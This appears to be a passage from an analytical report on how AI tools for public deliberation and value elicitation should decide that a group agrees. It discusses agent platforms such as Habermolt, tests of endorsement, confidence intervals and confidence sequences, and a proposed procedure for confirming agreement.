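Agents may also start out too similar for their agreement to mean much. In *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026), Flechtner reports on groups of five agents discussing 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies. Before deliberation, the average distance between two agents' survey answers was about 6.5, much smaller than the distance between human members even after they had deliberated (17.6, down from 18.8). In a small follow-up, profiles based on real members' answers raised the agents' starting distance to 27.7, but discussion then brought them no closer on which policies they preferred.

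If discussion ends when participants agree, AI agents standing in for people will stop almost immediately. Anthis and colleagues ran 1,000 discussions in which agents representing simulated people wrote a policy on swarms of AI agents. Every discussion ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed.

The researchers then asked the agents to divide a fixed budget between four priorities. The results were more varied, but agents had more influence on the final budget if their instructions told them to write longer messages or be less cooperative, or if they spoke later. People with identical preferences could therefore get different results depending on how they instructed their agents and when those agents spoke.

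### Habermolt: a deliberation with no automatic end

Habermolt is a public website where agents deliberate for real people who are absent (Low, Duys and colleagues, *HABERMOLT*, 2026). Each agent interviews its user and keeps notes on their views. At intervals the user sets, it looks through the open deliberations and joins those for which it judges its notes sufficient. It writes an opinion on the user's behalf, may propose a group statement, and ranks all the proposed statements. The platform then chooses a winner by the Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine also uses.

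A deliberation stays open unless its creator closes it. Agents can join or propose statements at any time, and the platform recalculates the winner. The Schulze method needs complete rankings, but earlier agents have not ranked a new statement, so the platform inserts it at the median position in each agent's existing ranking. The agent can move it later.

This can change the winner before most agents have considered the new statement, although Low and colleagues call it an unbiased starting position. Suppose five agents have ranked four statements, and agent 5 then writes statement E and ranks it first.

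| Agent | Ranking before E | Ranking after E |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D | A, B, **E**, C, D |
| 2 | C, D, A, B | C, D, **E**, A, B |
| 3 | A, C, B, D | A, C, **E**, B, D |
| 4 | B, D, A, C | B, D, **E**, A, C |
| 5 | A, B, C, D | **E**, A, B, C, D |

Before E arrived, A beat every other statement. E now beats each of the others by three agents to two and becomes the consensus statement, although four of the five agents have never assessed it. This can happen only when opinion is fairly evenly divided. If three of the first four agents had ranked A in their top two, A would have stayed ahead.

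Agents can correct these provisional positions on their next visit, but Low and colleagues found exactly one ranking per agent in each deliberation, which suggests that agents seldom reconsidered.

#### Similar opinions and vague statements

The language model may shape the opinions behind these rankings as much as the user does. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions in each deliberation were, on a scale where identical texts score 1. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes alone had an average similarity of 0.745, compared with 0.649 for those written after an interview on the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of the 54 opinions written without an interview began with the same phrase. Longer notes did not make opinions more distinctive.

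Only 33 opinions followed a topic interview, and the users who gave those interviews may already have had more distinctive views. Still, an organiser who counts similar opinions as agreement could mistake patterns the model repeats across opinions for views the users share.

The winning statements also tended to be vague. Low and colleagues used opinions from ten deliberations to compare Habermolt's process with nine other ways of producing a statement. Two language models, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, rated how well each statement represented the agents and how easily a government could act on it. The table shows how often they judged a statement more representative than a single model's summary, then how actionable they rated it, from 1 (a bare principle) to 5 (a drafted policy).

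| Method | More representative: OpenAI judge, Anthropic judge | Actionable: OpenAI judge, Anthropic judge |
|---|---|---|
| Habermolt | 62%, 93% | 2.2, 1.5 |
| One model told to be specific | 26%, 87% | 3.9, 2.9 |

As with an AI mediator's drafts, a statement that avoids specifics is easier to accept but less useful. The two judges differed on the size of this trade-off. The Anthropic model judged the specific statements to be nearly as representative as Habermolt's. People might judge the statements differently from both models, and Low and colleagues did not ask users to rate them.

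### When few people check the result

Keeping a deliberation open lets people correct mistakes that a deadline would otherwise make permanent. Habermolt's users can edit or withdraw anything their agents have written. A weekly email shows each user one recent action by their agent that may have misrepresented them.

Only 8 of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted by Habermolt ever revised one. The other 83 may have been satisfied or never looked, and the platform treats both cases alike. Leaving an opinion unrevised is weaker assent than silence in a meeting, where members have at least had a chance to hear the proposal. Habermolt's users may not even know that their agents have joined a deliberation. The current statement is therefore evidence of what the agents rank highly, but only weak evidence that their users endorse it.

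Editing an agent's notes changes what it writes in future, but it also leaves uncorrected the opinions the agent has already contributed elsewhere. The more deliberations an agent has joined, the more work its user must do to undo a single misunderstanding.

The few corrections that users explained suggest the kinds of errors other users may have missed. Some users softened claims that were too strong, for example by changing a description of AI from "essential" to "supporting" infrastructure. Habermolt forbids its agents to hedge or present both sides, which may have contributed to the overstatement. If many agents overstate their users' views in this way, a group will look more decided than its members are.

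More checking would help, but a user's approval doesn't prove that an agent represents them well. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026), Fell describes how 12 people helped design agents to represent their preferences about home energy. Ten strongly agreed that their agent represented them well. But when Fell gave the people and their agents new scenarios separately, agreement between each person and their agent ranged from full to almost none. Some people chose "neither" when asked whether they supported or opposed a proposal, but the agents never did. The agents' answers were also more alike than the people's, which users could not notice because each saw only their own agent.

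Some participants preferred their agent's answer to their own and adopted it, so approval may mean that the agent had represented their existing view or that it had given them a new one. Fell cautions that people's views on unfamiliar subjects vary anyway, so their later answers are not a fixed standard.

Anthis and colleagues had 746 people help set an AI safety budget in three ways: by joining a discussion with AI agents, by sending an agent to represent them, and by giving their views to a single AI system. Most preferred joining the discussion, and they preferred being represented by an agent to using the single system. They also changed their own views more when they took part directly. When agents reach agreement by changing their positions, the people they represent may still hold their original views.

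## How an AI tool for eliciting values should decide that a group agrees

The cut-off in *From Debate to Decision* and the likelihoods in Morandi's sequential test both came from questions with known answers. Value elicitation, which means finding out what people value in order to guide a policy or an AI system, has no such questions.

Part of the method still applies, because an organiser can check whether people who had no part in drafting a statement endorse it, even if there is no way to check whether it is right. After enough deliberations, the organiser might learn how much support in a drafting group usually leads to 70% support outside it, and set the cut-off at that level. Since the cut-off would predict endorsement rather than correctness, it matters what makes an endorsement worth counting.

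### Tests to use in place of an answer key

Asking people privately whether they endorse a statement is the easiest test to run and the hardest to justify leaving out, but it isn't enough alone, because people can sincerely endorse a statement too vague to settle anything. Participants also need more choices than yes and no, because "I endorse this", "I can accept this", "I reject this" and "I have no view" are different answers. An organiser who decides beforehand which answers count as agreement will avoid a dispute like the one over "okay" that followed the Dutch climate assembly's vote.

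An endorsement is more convincing if the person repeats it days later. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated some of the choices over two weeks. In the larger of their two studies, participants departed from their usual answer about 1% of the time on cases where nearly everyone agreed, and 12% to 14% of the time on contested cases. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, found rates of 6% to 20% among 404 people. Carelessness can't be the whole explanation, because answers varied more on cases that participants found harder, and somewhat more when they took longer to answer. A tool that accepted only very stable answers would therefore favour easy questions.

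As in a Delphi panel, people can switch in opposite directions and leave the total unchanged, so an organiser should also publish how many people endorsed the statement both times.

A person's later answer is not always better than their earlier one. Some participants in Keswani and colleagues' study relied on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have been tired. We can't tell which from their choices alone, so a tool should ask people why they changed their answers. Low and colleagues similarly suggest letting Habermolt users say whether they are correcting their agent's mistake or have changed their minds.

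Rewording the statement tests whether people agreed to its content or only to a phrase. Someone who has not seen the votes writes a second version, and the organiser shows each version to a random half of the group. "Close the main street to cars at weekends" might become "Allow only pedestrians, cyclists and deliveries on the main street at weekends". But a resident who would support only one of these versions may have noticed a real difference between them. The test also reliably detects only large differences in support. With 50 people per version and support around 80%, the two results would have to differ by about 16 points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

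Running the mediator again shows how much its statement depends on chance. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4o write statements for clusters of ten like-minded people and predicted how a larger group would rate them. About half the time, a single attempt did nearly as well as possible, but some attempts were poor. If a second run produces a different recommendation, the organiser has good reason not to declare agreement.

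A similar statement from the second run is much weaker evidence, because a model can repeat its own bias. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* reports that The Economist compared 25 leading models with the World Values Survey and found that the models' values were often more extreme than the average respondent's. The second run should therefore use another company's model. People should then judge whether the two statements conflict, since texts can share nearly all their words and still recommend opposite things.

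Concrete cases are the best way to expose empty agreement. Ten residents who all want a "safe and welcoming" street may disagree about whether to let a taxi drop off a passenger who can't walk far. vTaiwan's *Recursive Public*, a report on a public consultation about AI, counted 70% agreement as firm consensus and found it on 43 statements. Participants broadly agreed on matters such as transparency, but closer discussion revealed significant divisions over how to balance local culture and law with universal values.

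Whoever picks the cases can influence the result, so supporters and opponents should both submit some, and the organiser should choose among them at random. Disagreement about a case doesn't always undermine the principle, because two people who both value safety may expect different things of a taxi. The organiser should publish the cases that divided the group next to the statement.

Checking support within each subgroup guards against a majority outvoting everyone else. *Polis Deliberation Mirror*, a web page about a Polis exercise in March 2026, reports both overall and subgroup support for its leading statement, that schools should teach children to question what AI tells them. Support was 94% overall and 88% in the least favourable of three opinion groups. Reporting both figures is a good format, but the exercise had only 62 participants, who voted on about 11 of the 20 statements each,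 so the 88% may rest on a dozen or so votes.

Requiring the full threshold in every subgroup would be too strict. If 80% of each of four groups support a statement and the organiser samples 25 people from each, support in at least one sample will fall below a 70% threshold about 37% of the time. Requiring support from more than half of each sample would almost never reject the statement.

An organiser has to account for people who leave. Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks in the study by Keswani and colleagues, only 132 completed all five sessions. Suppose 24 of 30 members endorse a statement, and a week later only 25 reply, of whom 21 endorse it. Support seems to have risen from 80% to 84%. But support among all 30 could be anywhere from 70%, if the five absent members would all reject the statement, to 87%, if they would all endorse it, and the organiser should publish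 that range.

*Reasoning Jury* (2026) has several language models look for flaws in another model's reasoning and calculates a majority from only the jurors that finish. If three of nine fail to finish, the number needed drops from five to four. That may be harmless when software fails at random, but people in a group may leave because they object.

### Stopping, declaring and acting

Many tools merge three decisions: when to stop drafting, when to declare agreement and when to act on it. The consensus-building facilitator designed by Kato and colleagues changes the options until participants reach consensus, which ends the search, counts as agreement and selects the policy all at once. These decisions need different evidence because a mistake in each has different consequences.

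The rule for when to stop drafting can be loose, such as a cap on the number of rounds or a round without new objections, because stopping too early only means missing a better draft. *12 Angry AI Agents* (2026) simulates a film's jury and polls its twelve agents every 12 turns. If three polls in a row show no change, the program ends the discussion and records a hung jury, so a stalled discussion can end without being counted as agreement.

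Saying that a group agrees is a claim about people, so the organiser needs evidence from people, preferably ones who did not write the statement. The organiser should also publish dissenting views and the reason the discussion ended, as *Reasoning Jury* does for its AI jurors. *Reasoning Jury* also treats a flaw as agreed if one juror raised it and nobody contested it, but that rule is a poor model for public input.

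Whether to act depends on who has the authority and how easily they could reverse the decision. A council could close the street for three weekends on weaker evidence than it would need to dig up the road. It could also act after an ordinary vote, without agreement, as long as it doesn't call the result consensus. Tessler and colleagues keep the decision to act separate by treating an AI mediator's statements as proposals for people to approve or reject.

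### Who sets the rule and who knows it

A chair with a stake in the outcome can often get the result they want by choosing when to stop the discussion. A party with such a stake should therefore give up control of the stopping rule and the timing before anyone answers.

Public input to AI rarely works this way. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of over 1,000 people about how AI models should behave. OpenAI compared their views with its Model Spec, its own document on this, found that they mostly agreed, and made changes based on the disagreements. OpenAI wrote the document, judged how far people agreed with it and decided what to change, much as Anthropic chose the cut-off for Collective Constitutional AI.

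Several critics object to this concentration of control. DemNext's *Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance* points out that AI companies still set the agenda and that public input doesn't bind them, and asks whether a company can commission genuine democratic oversight of itself. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) argues that Anthropic's published constitution for its models is transparent but has no democratic authority. A termination rule is part of the procedure that turns people's input into rules, and *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) argues that an approach may be democratic in name only, depending on that procedure.

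One remedy is to put an outside body in charge of the rule. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, suggests a People's AI Constitution Council, which could oversee the rule if it were independent of the developers. It would need to oversee more than the threshold for agreement. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) argues that collective control also depends on who takes part at each stage, which design decisions are open to them and how their input affects the outcome.

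Participants should know the rule, even though impatient members may then agree in order to finish and others may vote tactically. Keeping the rule secret would prevent some of this, but then nobody could check that the organiser had followed it. A better compromise is to publish the rule, hide the running count and hold the vote on a fixed date, so that members gain nothing by agreeing early. In the experiment by Reshidi and colleagues, the voting rule mattered much less when groups chose their viewing time in advance.

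### What 24 endorsements out of 30 establish

Suppose 24 of 30 residents endorse a statement. If the claim is only about those 30, support is 80% and no further calculation is necessary. If the organiser drew them at random and wants to make a claim about the whole town, the result has a margin of error. One standard formula for a 95% interval, known as Wilson's, is:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

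Here p is the observed share (0.8), n is the sample size (30) and z is 1.96. The interval runs from about 63% to 90%. The vote therefore doesn't establish whether at least 70% of the town supports the statement, so the tool should report the result as "undetermined". If 80 of 100 people had endorsed the statement, the interval would be 71% to 87%, which is entirely above the 70% threshold.

The formula assumes that the sample is random and that the organiser checks the result only once. Volunteers are not a random sample, and members who helped write the statement may like it more than their neighbours do.

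### Checking while answers arrive

*Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) explains that an ordinary confidence interval is valid only if the organiser fixes the sample size or stopping time before seeing any data. An organiser who recalculates the interval after every answer and stops once its lower end passes 70% is again using optional stopping.

A confidence sequence solves this problem. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, define it as a series of intervals, one after each observation, that satisfies:

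P(θ is in Cₜ for every t) ≥ 95%

Here θ is the true level of support and Cₜ is the interval after t answers. The 95% probability covers all the intervals together, so the organiser may check the results constantly and stop for any reason.

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, give a simple way to build one. The organiser starts by treating every level of support as equally plausible and updates by Bayes' rule after each answer. For each level, the program calculates:

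Rₜ(θ) = starting probability of θ / current probability of θ

The interval contains every level for which this ratio is below 20. At the true level, the ratio is a martingale that starts at 1, so its expected value stays at 1. Because the ratio is also never negative, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The guarantee holds even if nobody believes the starting assumption, which avoids the problem with default priors that de Heide and Grünwald found. A poor starting assumption only makes the intervals wider.

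The table applies both methods to a random sample from a large population.

| Endorsements | Ordinary interval, one planned check | Confidence sequence, any number of checks |
|---|---|---|
| 24 of 30 | 63–90% | 53–96% |
| 80 of 100 | 71–87% | 65–91% |
| 240 of 300 | 75–84% | 71–87% |

According to Howard and colleagues, a confidence sequence, which lets an organiser check the result after every answer, is less than twice as wide as an ordinary confidence interval. It can still require more than twice as many people. If observed support stays at 80%, an organiser needs about 85 answers to rule out true support of 70% with one planned check, and about 225 with a confidence sequence.

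The method saves effort when the answer is clear. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas simulated calls to a community of 1,000 people, 650 of whom preferred one candidate. In a typical run, 123 calls were enough to establish that the candidate had a majority. In a similar example, it took 260 observations to rule out support of 55% or less, because 55% is closer than 50% to the true figure of 65%.

A confidence sequence corrects only for repeated checking, not for a biased sample or insincere answers. It also covers one statement at a time, so a mediator that tests ten statements must divide the 5% risk of error among them.

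### A proposed procedure

Parts of the procedure below have precedents. Konya, Schirch and colleagues drafted guidelines for AI assistants from points of agreement in public dialogues, refined them with input from experts and the public, and held a final vote. They tested this process three times in the United States. Fish and colleagues drafted statements about abortion from 100 people's opinions and had a new sample of 100 people rate them. The combination proposed here has not been tested.

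```
PROPOSAL: FIND OUT WHETHER A POPULATION AGREES

BEFORE ANYONE ANSWERS, an independent body publishes:
    the question, the population and who may act on the result
    threshold: 70% support; floor: over half of each named subgroup
    support:   "endorse" or "can accept" ("no view" is not support)
    cap:       2 statements, with up to 4 drafts of each
    cases:     6, chosen at random from those both sides submit
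    dates of the votes, expiry date, grounds for reopening

FOR each statement, up to 2:

    DRAFT with 30 people
        REPEAT up to 4 times:
            the mediator writes a draft
            members vote and criticise it in private
            STOP DRAFTING if nobody raises a new objection
        a different mediator writes a rival from the same opinions
        members may add rivals of their own
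        7 days later, members vote again and compare the rivals
        IF under 70% of the original 30 support the draft,
           or most members prefer a rival that conflicts with it:
               go to the next statement

    CONFIRM with 300 new people, chosen at random
        show each half a different wording
        ask everyone about the 6 cases
        hide the count until the closing date
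        support = supporters / everyone who started
        IF the whole 97.5% interval for support is above 70%,
           and each wording has over 70% support,
           and each subgroup passes the floor:
               DECLARE AGREEMENT
               list every case without 70% for one answer
               go to ACT

REPORT NO AGREEMENT if neither statement passes
    for each confirming vote, say whether support was
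        below 70%, undetermined, or too low in a subgroup
    publish all votes, drop-outs and main reasons on each side
    END

ACT only if the named authority decides to, and say when it will review

REOPEN at the expiry date, if 5% of the population asks,
    or if important facts change
```

The procedure allows two confirming votes, so each uses a 97.5% interval to keep the total risk of error below 5%. A statement then needs at least 228 supporters out of 300.

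Suppose the first statement is to close the main street to cars completely. After four drafts, 24 of the 30 members support it, and 22 do a week later. In the confirming vote, 216 of 300 (72%) support it, but the interval runs from 66% to 77%, so the result is undetermined.

The second statement would close the street only at weekends. Of 300 people, 249 support it, or 83%, with an interval of 78% to 87%. The 300 include 15 people who started but didn't finish, and leaving them out would have raised the figure to 87%. Support is 85% for one wording and 81% for the other, and 14 of 25 shopkeepers are in favour. At least 70% of respondents give the same answer on five of the six cases, but they split 52% to 48% on the sixth, which is about taxis. The organiser therefore declares agreement on weekend closure and reports that residents are divided on taxis.

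If neither statement had passed, the organiser could have published several statements that represent different sections of the town. Fish and colleagues did this for abortion, producing five statements, each meant to represent a fifth of the public. In the fresh sample, 84 out of 100 people said the statement matched to them captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". The matching was designed to maximise these ratings, which makes the result look better, but it still suggests that an AI tool can describe a disagreement in terms that both sides recognise. Fish and colleagues also propose letting participants vote on one another's statements alongside the AI's, so that people make the final decision. The rivals in the drafting stage serve the same purpose.

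The conditions for reopening address a common criticism of public input to AI. *The urban right to AI* (2026) notes that participation is often brief and rarely includes a right to contest, audit or recommission a system after launch. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that democratic legitimacy also depends on people being able to withdraw consent later.

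An organiser could watch for this by asking a few randomly chosen residents each week whether they still support the closure. A confidence sequence suits this kind of repeated check. The methods of Howard and colleagues allow the true level of support to change, but they then estimate its average since the count began, so a recent fall would show up late unless the organiser restarted the count periodically.

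### Objections to the procedure

The procedure is expensive and repeated questions tire people, so only the 30 drafters answer twice, while each of the 300 outsiders answers once. A smaller confirming panel would save money but reject too many widely supported statements. With 100 people, a statement would need 81 supporters, and one that 80% of the town supported would fail more than half the time. With 300, the same statement would pass about 96% of the time. When little is at stake, the organiser can skip the confirming vote and report only that 24 of the 30 drafters endorsed the statement.

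Hold-outs are harder to deal with. No individual can block agreement, but the floor for subgroups means that 13 of the 25 shopkeepers could, although they make up only about 4% of the panel. That may be right for people who stand to lose their livelihoods, but giving every group that asks a veto would be hard to defend. The independent body has to name the subgroups before it knows how they will vote. The veto applies only to the declaration of agreement. The council can still close the street after an ordinary vote and answer for having overruled the shopkeepers, so holding out doesn't automatically preserve the status quo.

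Stable answers may also reflect only indifference, which might be true of Habermolt's rarely revised opinions. Suppose 150 people on the panel support a statement, 20 reject it and 130 have no view. Support is 88% among those with a view but 50% overall, and the procedure uses the lower figure. This may block a harmless proposal that hardly anyone minds. The organiser can still report that few people object, which may be enough to justify a small, reversible change.

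Some people say yes to almost anything, and an organiser can test for this by showing the opposite statement to a separate random sample. If 83% of one sample support closing the street at weekends and 40% of the other support keeping it open, at least 23% of people would probably have agreed to whichever statement they were shown.

Giving a vote's result an expiry date lets a town act now and requires it to ask again later. This addresses the deepest objection to closing a vote, that reflection on values should never end, which is close to Palomo Hernández's criticism of the Habermas Machine. Without a closing date, whoever acts on the current tally chooses when to count it. Endless consultation also harms people who have to live under worse rules in the meantime. American patients, doctors and advocates took 20 years to rework the rules for allocating donated kidneys, according to Tessler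 and colleagues, who consider the results better and fairer.

A repeat vote is harder to interpret when the statement has guided the training of an AI model. People who use the model may come to share its values, so the later vote would partly measure the model's influence. An organiser could compare their votes with those of people who don't use the model, as long as enough such people remain.
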